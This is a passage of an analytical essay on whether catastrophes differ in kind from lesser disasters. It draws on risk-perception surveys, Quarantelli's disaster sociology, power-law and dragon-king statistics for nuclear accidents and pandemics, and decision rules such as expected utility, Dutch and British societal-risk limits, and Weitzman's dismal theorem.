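Klinke and Renn relied on judgement when they claimed that some traits usually go together. An earlier American study, *The nature of technological hazard* (Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic, 1983), had looked for such clusters statistically. It scored 93 technological hazards on 12 physical, biological and social measures, including how many people each hazard killed in a year, the most that a single event could kill, how long the harm took to appear, and whether the technology was designed to kill living things.

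They then used factor analysis, a method that combines each group of measures that rise and fall together into one composite measure, called a factor. For example, it might combine people's height, arm length and shoe size into a factor for body size. The analysis of the 93 hazards produced five factors. Robert Kates later gave an example of each in *Managing Technological Hazards*: pesticides for the intention to kill living things, asbestos for long-lasting and delayed harm, jumbo jets for catastrophe, motor vehicles for constant everyday harm, and acid rain for damage on a global scale.

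The catastrophic factor combined the largest number of people that one event could kill with the rarity of such events. Deaths per year belonged to a different factor. This is good evidence that the number of people a technology usually kills in a year is a poor guide to how many it could kill in one event. Road crashes kill far more people each year than aircraft accidents do, but a single road crash almost never kills more than a few dozen. When two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, 583 people died, more than in any other aviation accident.

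The Tenerife figure also shows how low the threshold for "catastrophic" is here, since a few hundred deaths would be near the bottom of the scales used for nuclear war or human extinction. More importantly, a factor is a continuous scale on which every hazard has a score, and even skateboards have a score for catastrophe, though a low one. Hohenemser and colleagues later grouped the hazards with extreme scores, including a group called "rare catastrophes", but they had to choose how extreme a score should be. Their result supports treating catastrophic potential as a separate dimension of risk, but it does not show a gap between catastrophes and lesser accidents.

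In pilot experiments with members of the public, Hohenemser and colleagues report that people understood the profiles and that the profiles seemed to capture much of what worried them about hazards. If so, experts and the public disagree partly because experts count annual deaths while the public also considers the other factors.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic, a psychologist and the third member of that team, had already been studying those worries directly. In 1978 he published a survey with Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and others. In it, 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, rated 30 activities and technologies on nine traits, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the ratings were correlated.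 For example, people who saw a risk as voluntary usually also saw it as familiar and controllable. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) contrasts this approach with that of the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who focused on possible outcomes and their probabilities. The two approaches may suit different people. In a follow-up to the original study, League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of 15 experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths and had no relation to the nine traits.

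Slovic and his colleagues then extended the survey to 90 hazards and 18 traits, which gave them more than 50,000 ratings. One factor, dread, explained most of the variation. Hazards scored high on it if people saw them as uncontrollable, involuntary, usually fatal, unfair, dangerous to future generations and capable of killing many people at once. The second factor was unfamiliarity, which covered risks that are new, invisible, delayed and poorly understood by science. A third reflected how many people were exposed. Reactor accidents scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles scored low on both. People dreaded handguns but found them familiar, while microwave ovens scored low on dread and high on unfamiliarity.

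Whether catastrophe stands apart therefore depends on what researchers measure. Catastrophic potential formed its own factor when Hohenemser and colleagues scored the hazards themselves, but it merged with lack of control, unfairness and the rest of dread when Slovic asked people for their opinions. Someone who fears a nuclear accident may fear the number of deaths or resent that a company imposed the danger on her without asking. Slovic's factors cannot separate these motives because the hazards that could kill many people also tended to be ones people had not chosen.

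Dread is nevertheless a useful measure. In these surveys, people rated hazards with high dread scores as riskier and wanted governments to regulate them more strictly. Dread comes closer than Beck's theory to explaining why people expect catastrophe from some dangers and not others, although it describes the hazards people fear without fully explaining why they fear them. Like Klinke and Renn's criterion of mobilisation, it predicts public reactions better than it predicts deaths.

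A hazard's origin still has some bearing on these traits. In *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic asked 68 people about the danger that 5 natural and 28 technological hazards pose to the environment. They report that the natural and technological hazards received similar overall ratings but very different ratings on individual traits.

### Do the factors depend on the questions?

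Factor analysis can only group the measures that researchers put into it. If Hohenemser and colleagues had not measured the largest number of people that one event could kill, they could hardly have found a catastrophic factor. If they had included six versions of that measure, the catastrophic factor might have become the strongest. The results also depend on the choice of hazards. Their list contained only technologies, and adding earthquakes and epidemics might have changed which measures grouped together.

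In *Fear of Technological Hazards*, Pilisuk and Acredolo (1988) surveyed 452 people in agricultural, suburban and high-technology areas and got very different results from Slovic's. They asked how concerned people were about dangers such as contaminated drinking water and nuclear war, and found that a single factor explained 50.4% of the variation. People who worried about one hazard tended to worry about all of them. Women, members of minorities and people with less education were more concerned on average, and Pilisuk and Acredolo argue that technology had brought these groups fewer advantages than affluent white men.

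This finding conflicts with Slovic's less than it seems to, because Slovic mostly averaged people's answers to compare hazards, while Pilisuk and Acredolo compared people. Anxious people could worry more about everything, and nearly everybody could still dread reactors more than bicycles.

Repeating the surveys with other people and other questions is a better test of whether the factors are an artefact. Slovic found dread and unfamiliarity again when he used more hazards and more traits. *Risk Perception in Poland* reports that researchers in Hungary and Norway, who used nearly the same 90 hazards, found factors similar but not identical to the American ones. These results make it unlikely that the dread factor appeared only because of one list of hazards or the people surveyed in one Oregon town. They are weaker evidence that no important trait is missing, because the Hungarian and Norwegian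 researchers took their nine traits from the American surveys.

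## Whether catastrophes differ in kind from lesser disasters

The American study of 93 technologies found that the potential for catastrophe varies along a scale with no obvious gap, but it scored technologies rather than particular events. Researchers have looked for a gap among actual events in two ways. Disaster sociologists ask whether organisations and communities stop working normally in the worst events. Physicists and statisticians ask whether the worst events are too large to fit the pattern of the rest. The answers can conflict about the same event. Sociologists classed Hurricane Andrew, which hit southern Florida in 1992, as a catastrophe, but statisticians found that its cost fitted the same pattern as other large losses.

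### Quarantelli's six differences

Quarantelli distinguishes three levels of crisis. In an everyday emergency, such as a house fire, local services follow their usual procedures. In a disaster, they have to work with many organisations they don't know. The SSRC essay cites a fire at a Canadian factory where a researcher counted 348 organisations, including 31 fire departments. Local services also have to give up some of their independence and accept different standards. Hospitals, for example, give each patient less care so that they can treat more people.

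He argues that a catastrophe is a further jump, and lists six ways in which it differs from a disaster:

1. Most buildings suffer heavy damage, including those the emergency services use. In 1989 Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, so people could not move in with friends or relatives nearby, as they usually do. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake devastated some neighbourhoods but destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, and only 4.9% of residents in a survey reported great damage to their building. Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans in 2005.
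2. Local officials cannot do their jobs, so outsiders have to take over. The 2004 tsunami killed nearly all the medical staff in some Indonesian towns. In New Orleans perhaps a third of the police failed to report for duty or left, though Quarantelli warns that this figure is anecdotal.
3. Nearby communities cannot help. Small towns on the Mississippi coast would normally have expected help from New Orleans after a hurricane, but Katrina had struck New Orleans too.
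4. Nearly all everyday activities stop at once. By contrast, on the afternoon of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, which Quarantelli counts as a disaster, 12,000 people went to the horse races as usual.
5. National media cover the event for longer and check their stories less carefully, so more rumours spread.
6. National leaders become directly involved, and a symbolic visit is no longer enough. After Katrina, the weak position of the federal emergency agency within a larger department became a major problem.

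This list grew over time. *Disasters and Catastrophes* (Quarantelli, 1993) gave four differences, with Hurricane Andrew as the main example, and did not include the media or politics. No version specifies how many of the differences an event must show, or how much damage counts as "most". Quarantelli illustrated the collapse of everyday life in a catastrophe with the 1974 tornado in Xenia, Ohio, which destroyed 39% of the homes and severely damaged another 19%. But Dayton, about 15 miles away, was largely unharmed and could send help.

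The differences are clearest among organisations and societies. In a catastrophe, agencies take longer than in a lesser disaster to work out what has happened, give one another less accurate information and find it harder to coordinate. Individuals behave much the same in both. They rarely panic, they usually leave with their families, and neighbours help one another. After the 1988 earthquake in Armenia, which Quarantelli calls catastrophic, survivors did most of the search and rescue.

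Looting may be an exception. In 2000 he wrote that it was as rare in catastrophes as in disasters. After Katrina he acknowledged that some had occurred, though he still thought helpful behaviour was far more common.

It makes sense that organisations would change more than individuals. A person can dig a neighbour out of the rubble by hand, but an ambulance service needs fuel, telephones, staff and a working hospital. But the evidence is limited, because Quarantelli mostly compared examples he had picked, and he wrote about Katrina before anyone had studied it systematically.

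He also judges a loss by its size relative to the community. Losing fifty homes might not even be a disaster for a large city, but it would be catastrophic for a small village. The death toll can therefore be a poor guide to whether an event is a catastrophe. The Mexico City earthquake, his example of a disaster, killed at least 5,000 people, while Hugo killed only a handful on St Croix.

The distinction still affects planning. Most emergency plans depend on the fire station being intact and the next town sending help, but a plan for a catastrophe has to work without either.

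### Does Covid-19 fit?

Quarantelli left wars and terrorist attacks out of his account because the people involved intend to do harm. He wrote in 1993 that the account applied mainly to sudden events and less well to epidemics and droughts, so Covid-19 is hard to place in his categories. In *Not All Disasters Are Disasters*, Savitt and Montano (2026) examine the American response to the pandemic and conclude that "catastrophe" fits best, though imperfectly.

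The pandemic fits much of the description of a catastrophe. For the first time, every state and local emergency agency in the country was responding at once, so the usual help from neighbouring areas did not arrive. Schools and businesses closed, existing plans proved inadequate, and the pandemic dominated national news and politics. But houses and power lines were undamaged, and most local leaders could still do their jobs. The pandemic also lasted for years and came in waves, which gave agencies a chance to learn from one wave before the next.

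The long duration may also have changed how individuals behaved. Savitt and Montano report that some people began to act destructively, and suggest that a tornado is over too quickly for such behaviour to spread. If so, Quarantelli's finding that individuals behave well may hold only for short events.

Savitt and Montano want researchers either to widen the category of catastrophe or to add a new one. If the category included events that leave every building standing, planners could no longer infer from the label that many people will have nowhere to sleep. Covid-19 shows that some of the six differences can be present without the others, so it may be better to plan for each one separately. A city needs its own stock of medical supplies for both a pandemic and a hurricane like Katrina, because in both cases its neighbours may have none to spare. It needs emergency shelters mainly for the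 hurricane.

### One curve for small and large events

The statistical test starts from a regularity called a power law, which many kinds of event follow at least roughly:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here X is the size of an event, P(X > x) is the chance that this size exceeds x, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. With α = 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, so if 100 floods each kill more than ten people, about ten of them will kill more than 100 and about one will kill more than 1,000.

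The exponent α also determines whether most of the harm comes from small events or large ones. Suppose we sort floods into groups by number of deaths, such as 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on. The average flood in each group kills ten times as many people as the average flood in the group below. With α = 1, each group has a tenth as many floods as the one below, so every group causes the same total number of deaths. With α = 2, it has only a hundredth as many, and small floods cause most of the deaths. With α = 0.5, it has about a third as many, and large floods cause most of the deaths.

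| α | Events ten times as large are | Harm from each group, compared with the group below | Typical share of the largest of 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as rare | one tenth | about 2% |
| 1 | 10 times as rare | the same | about 15% |
| 0.5 | about 3 times as rare | about 3 times as much | half or more |

When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. The average of the recorded events tends to keep rising as the record gets longer, because eventually an event occurs that outweighs most of what came before. In reality, the size of an event is always limited, at least by the number of people on Earth.

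Such low exponents are common. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) gives about 0.67 for the energy of earthquakes, 0.3 to 0.5 for the area of wildfires and 0.4 for the intensity of wars. *Not Normal* reports 0.6 to 1.3 for spacecraft failures and 1.5 to 2 for failures of electricity grids. Natural, technological and societal events can therefore all have heavy tails. These figures don't translate directly into deaths, since a huge wildfire may burn only uninhabited forest. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* also points out that several curves can describe the same hazard, and that researchers often use the one their discipline prefers.

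If events of all sizes follow one power law, their distribution has the same shape at every scale, so any threshold for catastrophe is a choice rather than a natural boundary. If the tail exponent α is 1, for example, half of the events that kill more than 100 people kill more than 200, and half of those that kill more than a million kill more than two million.

Many seismologists think that a great earthquake starts as a small one and keeps growing, and that nothing in its first moments reveals how large it will become. Large events can still do most of the harm, so catastrophes may matter most even if they aren't a separate kind of event.

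### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette thinks that some extreme events are too large for the curve that fits the others, and that a different mechanism produces them. He calls them dragon kings. "King" refers to monarchs whose fortunes are too large for the power law that fits their subjects' wealth, and "dragon" to an animal of a different kind from the rest. One of his examples is Paris, which is several times larger than one would expect from the sizes of other French cities. He attributes this to centuries of centralised government.

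Stock-market crashes show how a different mechanism can produce unexpectedly large events. Sornette considers a market that falls by 10% in one day about once every four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If each day's loss were independent of the last, three such days in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and occur about once in four million years. Crashes of that size have happened many times in recent decades. The calculation fails because falling prices lead more people to sell during a crash, so the losses are not independent.

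Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the mechanism. In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) describe a study in which rats received a drug that causes seizures. In nine rats on a low dose, the sizes of the seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest dose they could tolerate, some seizures were too large to fit that pattern. Sornette and Ouillon explain that the higher dose made the brain cells influence one another more strongly, so more of them fired together.

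A simple mechanical model behaves similarly. If someone drags a row of blocks, joined by springs, across a surface, the blocks slip in groups of many sizes. With stiffer springs, all the blocks sometimes slip at once, and this happens more often than one would predict from the frequency of smaller slips.

How catastrophes arise affects whether they can be predicted. If they are just small events that kept growing, nobody can know in advance which ones will grow. A separate mechanism might give some warning. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, applies this idea to politics and proposes monitoring the news for signs that a country is approaching a sudden cascade of violence or a collapse of legitimacy.

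The definition has become rather loose, however. Sornette and Ouillon classify hurricanes as dragon kings because they draw energy from warm seas in a way that ordinary storms do not. Yet the largest rainfall events, including hurricanes, are rarer than a power law would predict. If a different mechanism is enough to make an event a dragon king, even when the event is not unexpectedly large, then tests of event size can no longer count against the theory.

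Causes pose a similar problem. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024) defines dragon kings as events that arise within a system, but it also lists outside shocks among the possible causes, such as the meteorite associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs.

Whether large earthquakes differ in kind from smaller ones is still an open question. Li and colleagues cite evidence from 14 regions around the Pacific that earthquakes above about magnitude 8.1 follow a different curve from smaller ones. They also describe computer simulations in which some ruptures stop by themselves, at magnitudes of up to about 6.5, while others continue until a strong barrier stops them. But they acknowledge that seismologists have no usable method for settling the question.

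### Hurricane Andrew and the choice of curve

An event is too large only relative to some curve, and a different curve may make it look ordinary. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, showed this with American losses from natural catastrophes between 1990 and 2004, along with losses from the September 11 attacks and the 2003 blackout. The three largest losses came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and September 11.

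Janczura and Weron fitted a power law to the upper part of the data, leaving out the top 1% so that the extremes could not distort the fit. The exponent was about 0.97, and all three of the largest losses lay within the range expected by chance. With a curve fitted to all the losses, two of the three looked like outliers. Janczura and Weron found the same pattern in falls of the American NASDAQ share index and concluded that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature".

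Sornette and Ouillon replied that the share data follow one curve for the smallest 90% of falls and another for the largest 10%, which suggests a second mechanism. The bend in the data needs explaining, but the largest 10% amounts to about 150 falls in thirty years, or five a year, and dragon kings are supposed to be rare. Janczura and Weron's explanation, that the first curve was a poor fit, requires fewer assumptions.

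### Testing nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry is a natural place to look for dragon kings because a few accidents did so much of the damage. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014, counting any unintended event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including evacuation, clean-up, fines and $6 million for every death. Because small accidents often go unreported, they limited their analysis of costs to accidents above $20 million.

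Accidents of this size had become less frequent since the 1970s, and by 2014 there was about one a year worldwide. The median cost had also fallen, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the costs after 1980 followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.55, which makes very expensive accidents much more likely than the earlier record suggests. Fukushima, at $166 billion, accounted for about 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents. With an exponent this low, the largest event typically accounts for half or more of the total, so Fukushima's share does not by itself show that it was a dragon king.

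No one can calculate the average cost of nuclear accidents without assuming how much the worst possible one would cost. Wheatley and colleagues put the average at $1.5 billion if the maximum is the cost of Fukushima, $5.4 billion if it is ten times that, and $20 billion if it is a hundred times that.

Wheatley and colleagues' main evidence for dragon kings comes from 15 nuclear accidents that scored above 3.5 on a scale where each extra point means ten times as much radioactivity released. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union all scored between 7 and 8. The next largest scored about 5, so it released less than a hundredth as much radioactivity as any of those four. They suggest that beyond this level one failure sets off another and the accident runs out of control.

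A single curve fitted all 15 releases less well than a model that adds a separate cluster for the largest ones (p = 0.04). If the single curve were correct, a difference in fit at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 25.

The evidence from costs was weaker. A test of the three most expensive accidents, Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan, gave p-values of around 0.1. Wheatley and colleagues thought there were too few accidents to describe a separate group and continued to use power laws for costs.

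### The trouble with a handful of extremes

The result for radiation depends heavily on which test is used. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) applied several tests to the same radiation data. The table gives some of the p-values, and lower values are stronger evidence for dragon kings.

| Test | 15 largest releases | 20 largest releases |
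|---|---|---|
| Single curve against a curve with a cluster | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| A test designed to find dragon kings | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Testing the largest releases one at a time | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Wheatley and Sornette trust the cluster test most, with good reason. Tests that look at one event at a time are prone to masking, in which several extremes of similar size keep each other from standing out. But the researchers could already see the cluster when they judged which test was suitable, and they preferred the 15 largest releases to the 20 largest because the curve fitted them better. Making such choices after looking at the data makes a p-value less convincing.

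Choosing the wrong curve can also make ordinary events look like outliers. In simulations with 30 events and no real outliers, Wheatley and Sornette found that a test meant to give false alarms 10% of the time could give them 30% to 50% of the time. With so few events, they often had no way to tell that the curve was wrong.

The cluster has only four events, so an error in one of them matters a great deal. Three Mile Island's score of 7.9 implies that it released about four-fifths as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. But the official inquiry in 1979 estimated that it released between 2.4 and 13 million curies, nearly all as gases that soon dispersed. A release of that size would score between 6.2 and 7 on the same scale, which would put the accident in the gap that supposedly separates the dragon kings from the rest.

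The estimated costs have changed too. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016), a university press release on the finished study, puts the cost of Chernobyl at $259 billion, about eight times the figure of a year earlier. With this revision, Chernobyl replaced Fukushima as the most expensive accident. The two together cost about five times as much as all the other accidents combined, so the distribution of costs still has a heavy tail.

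One remedy is to study near misses, which are much more common than disasters. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, did this with a larger database of events that could have led to an accident, and again found a power law with a separate group of runaway events at the top. But researchers have to use a model to estimate how close each near miss came to disaster, so the result depends partly on that model.

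Whether catastrophes appear to differ in kind also depends on how researchers count events. Wheatley and Sornette found that deaths in epidemics since 1960 followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.05, and that earlier pandemics such as the 1918 influenza were far too large to fit it. They attribute the size of the 1918 pandemic to wartime troop movements, which spread the virus, and to censorship, which delayed the response.

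Covid-19 would be a clearer outlier than most of their examples. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If Wheatley and Sornette's curve held at that size, an epidemic that deadly would occur about once every 28,000 years. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 million people only a century earlier, so the curve is clearly wrong for pandemics.

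The database mostly recorded outbreaks within single countries, but Wheatley and Sornette added worldwide totals for the pandemics. Combining deaths from many countries would make a pandemic look exceptional even if the disease behaved the same way in each, so the comparison does not prove that pandemics are a different kind of event.

### How one hurricane can be both

Hurricane Andrew damaged or destroyed the great majority of houses around Homestead, in southern Florida, along with many police stations, fire stations and medical centres. Quarantelli therefore called it a catastrophe. Janczura and Weron found nothing unusual about its cost. Both can be right, because an event's place in the distribution of losses depends on how large the loss was, not how concentrated it was.

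Three Mile Island is the opposite case. Wheatley and colleagues counted it as a dragon king because of the radiation it released, but the accident left the local hospitals, police and fire services intact.

Quarantelli's comparison shows that some events disable the organisations that would normally respond, and that people need different plans for them. It does not show that the hazard itself differed in kind. The statistical test can show that the largest events are too frequent or too large to fit a particular curve. To show that a different mechanism produced them, researchers need separate evidence, such as the experiments on rats, and they rarely have it for disasters. The test also does not measure whether anyone will be able to help.

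A difference in kind can therefore arise in the community even if there is none in the hazard. Flood heights in a town might follow a smooth curve, but its levee has a fixed height. Water just below the top of the levee does almost no damage, while a slightly higher flood could fill the streets and shut down the hospital. If people then die because they can't get treatment, the death toll jumps too. A researcher who counted deaths in many such towns might find a group of exceptionally bad floods that would not stand out in measurements of water height alone.

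## Whether catastrophic risks call for a different decision rule

Suppose risk A kills 100 people every year, and risk B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both cause 100 expected deaths a year, so a rule that minimises expected deaths ranks them equally. Someone who thinks B is worse could still minimise expected harm but count more than the initial deaths. Losing a million people at once might also bring down the hospitals and farms that would have kept others alive, so it might be more than 10,000 times as bad as losing 100. Or they could give the worst outcome more weight than its probability warrants. Only this second approach would mean that catastrophic risks need their own decision rule.

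The right rule may also depend on how much people know about the danger. Stefánsson (2020), in *Catastrophic Risk*, distinguishes four situations:

| What people know about the catastrophe | Example | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| its probability | asteroid strike | expected utility, perhaps with changes |
| how its probability compares with others | severe global warming | cautious versions of expected utility, precaution, waiting for evidence |
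| only that it could happen | human extinction caused by AI | choosing the least bad worst case, waiting, keeping options open |
| not even that | none, by definition | no agreed rule |

### Known probabilities

Economists usually average utilities instead of deaths. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and it need not be proportional to the death toll. If a million deaths are 20,000 times as bad as 100 deaths, then B is twice as bad as A under the ordinary rule, without any special treatment of catastrophes.

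However, someone who maximises expected utility has to accept a small enough chance of any catastrophe for the sake of a modest gain. Stefánsson imagines a project that would raise world income by 0.1% but carry some chance of human extinction. Some people would refuse it however small that chance, yet most of us would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, at a slight risk of death. The comparison is imperfect because the pedestrian risks only her own life and chooses to do so, but it does show that people don't normally refuse every chance of disaster.

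An absolute rule against catastrophe also needs a threshold. A government that always picked the option with the lowest chance of killing a million people would let 999,999 people die for certain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a million deaths. Stefánsson cites a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that aversion to outcomes below a threshold conflicts even with principles weaker than expected utility theory.

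It is also unclear which deaths should be counted as a single outcome. In 2000 a fire on a funicular train at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Few people would call the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010 a catastrophe. But Stefánsson argues that if raising the speed limit caused 155 extra road deaths, one might count them as a single outcome of that decision. A special rule for catastrophes would then apply to the decision to raise the speed limit, but not to the same number of road deaths without a common cause. By the same reasoning, A might be a catastrophe if one bad law caused all of its deaths.

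Regulators often depart from averaging in the opposite direction by ignoring risks below some very small probability. This saves time, but small risks add up. If each of 1,000 chemicals has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a regulator who considers them one at a time might dismiss them all, although together they carry about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

### Limits on large accidents

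Some safety regulators do set stricter limits on accidents that could kill many people at once. Under a long-standing Dutch guideline, the yearly chance of an accident that kills n or more people near a dangerous site should not exceed

10^(−3)/n²

The guideline starts at ten deaths, and authorities can exceed it if they explain why. The British benchmark comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk from a site as intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000. Analysts often extend this to accidents of other sizes by making the permitted chance of n or more deaths proportional to 1/n.

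| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guideline, per year | British benchmark, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million or more | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 100 million |

Regulators wrote both limits for single sites, so the last row is only an illustration. B would exceed the British limit by a factor of 10,000 and the Dutch one by a factor of 100 billion. For a million deaths, the Dutch limit allows one accident in about 70,000 times the age of the universe. Nobody could check that a site met it, because the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far larger.

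Only the Dutch guideline penalises large accidents beyond their expected death toll. Suppose A's 100 victims all died in one accident each year. A would then exceed the British limit by a factor of 10,000, as B does. A would exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of 10 million, and B exceeds it by a factor 10,000 times larger.

Limits for single sites don't control the total national risk. If 1,000 Dutch sites each had a 1 in 10 million chance a year of an accident that killed 100 people, every site would meet the guideline, but the country would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year.

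British practice is also milder than the benchmark suggests. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large stocks of dangerous substances, the policy is not to force companies to reduce risks that are a concern only because of the number of people exposed, but inspectors do encourage cheap voluntary measures. However, companies generally have to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

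### Equal chances or fewer deaths at once

Aversion to catastrophe can conflict with fairness. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) for people who want to spread risk equally and judge outcomes only by the number of deaths. Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village. The table combines his examples, and the expected number of deaths is one in every row.

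| Option | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A separate coin toss for each doctor | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin toss decides which doctor dies | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One coin toss decides whether both die or neither does | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who wants to share the risk will prefer separate coin tosses to Ann's certain death. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the utilities of no deaths, one death and two deaths. Her preference means that

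¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

She must therefore also prefer an even chance of losing both doctors or neither to the certain loss of one. But someone averse to catastrophe would choose to lose one doctor, because the village would still have the other.

The third option in the table avoids the conflict. A single coin toss decides who dies, so Ann and Bob have equal chances and the village always keeps a doctor. Someone who counts only deaths can't distinguish this from choosing Ann, so the conflict depends on ignoring how the victim is selected. It also depends on the two doctors facing independent risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the result to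 linked risks.

People's risks from real hazards are usually positively correlated, which makes large losses of life more likely. A flood that drowns one villager, for example, is likely to drown her neighbour. People can sometimes reduce this correlation. If a company's directors take separate flights, each faces the same risk as before, but the company is much less likely to lose them all. Ordinary expected utility theory can account for the benefit of having somebody left to run the company.

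It is unclear whether most people are averse to catastrophe. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* describes a survey that compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with a small independent risk for every member. In a group of 100, independent risks of 1% would give a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. The results suggested that a majority would choose the certain single death, which rules out multiple deaths. But taken together, later studies have found more evidence against aversion to catastrophe than for it.

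### Accidents as signals

Many proposals for weighing large accidents make the social cost of an accident proportional to the number of deaths raised to some power. With a power of 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths. The Dutch guideline in effect uses this power, while the extended British benchmark uses a power of 1.

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue that no formula based only on the number of deaths can adequately model an accident's impact on society. One reason is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A train crash that kills dozens of passengers may change little if everyone understands how trains crash. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody immediately, but it suggested that engineers understood reactors less well than they had thought.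 The US nuclear regulator did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012, although orders had been falling before the accident.

A signal can be a good reason to spend more on safety. If an accident reveals a fault that fifty other plants share, fixing it in all of them may save far more people than the accident killed. The same reasoning applies to a near miss with no deaths, which would be valued at zero under a formula based on a power of N. This is a reason to predict an accident's consequences properly, but it doesn't require changing the rule of averaging them.

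### Partly known probabilities

For many risks, people can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. Suppose the chance of a climate catastrophe is between 10% and 20%, the catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a policy costing 12 units would prevent it. The expected loss without the policy is then between 10 and 20 units, so expected loss alone doesn't show whether the policy is worth adopting.

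A cautious rule called maxmin expected utility judges each option by the worst expected value in its range. Here it compares a loss of 20 with a cost of 12, so it favours the policy. A less cautious version takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected values. With equal weights the loss is 15, which still favours the policy, but with only a tenth of the weight on the worst value the loss is 11, which is less than the policy's cost.

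Both rules agree with ordinary expected utility when the range of probabilities narrows to a single value. They therefore address not knowing the probabilities more than they address catastrophe, and could apply equally well to a farmer who doesn't know how likely frost is. The drawback is that someone has to choose the range and the degree of pessimism, and either choice may decide the answer.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

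In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary averaging can itself make extreme caution unavoidable. He asked how much society should give up now to be sure of having one more unit of consumption in the distant future, and found that under certain assumptions there is no upper limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

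The theorem depends on how valuable extra consumption is to poor people. In his main example, the value of an extra unit is proportional to

C^(−η)

where C is consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. As consumption approaches zero, the value of a dollar grows without limit.

Weitzman also assumes that nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary. People have to estimate this spread from a limited number of observations, and their prior knowledge does not firmly rule out a very large one. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns even a normal distribution, in which extremes are very rare, into one with a heavy tail, here in the logarithm of consumption. Each step down in the logarithm divides consumption by the same factor, so the value of a dollar grows exponentially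 while the probability falls only as a power law. However small the probability is at first, the growth in value eventually outweighs its decline, so the average value of a dollar is infinite.

More data lower the level of consumption at which this happens but never prevent it. With η at 2 and about ten observations, the value of a dollar starts to rise faster than the probability falls only when consumption is below roughly 0.4% of today's, long after people would have starved. With a hundred observations, the level is too low to have any physical meaning. The infinite result therefore comes from extending the formula into a range where it no longer describes human life.

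Weitzman keeps the result finite by adding a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He calculates it from how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. The minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if he values survival at 100 times annual consumption per person, which is close to estimates for individual lives, and 0.1% if he values it at 1,000 times. But the result still rises without limit as the value of survival rises, and nobody knows what value to put on civilisation. He interprets this as support for a "generalized precautionary principle" when possible losses have no firm limit.

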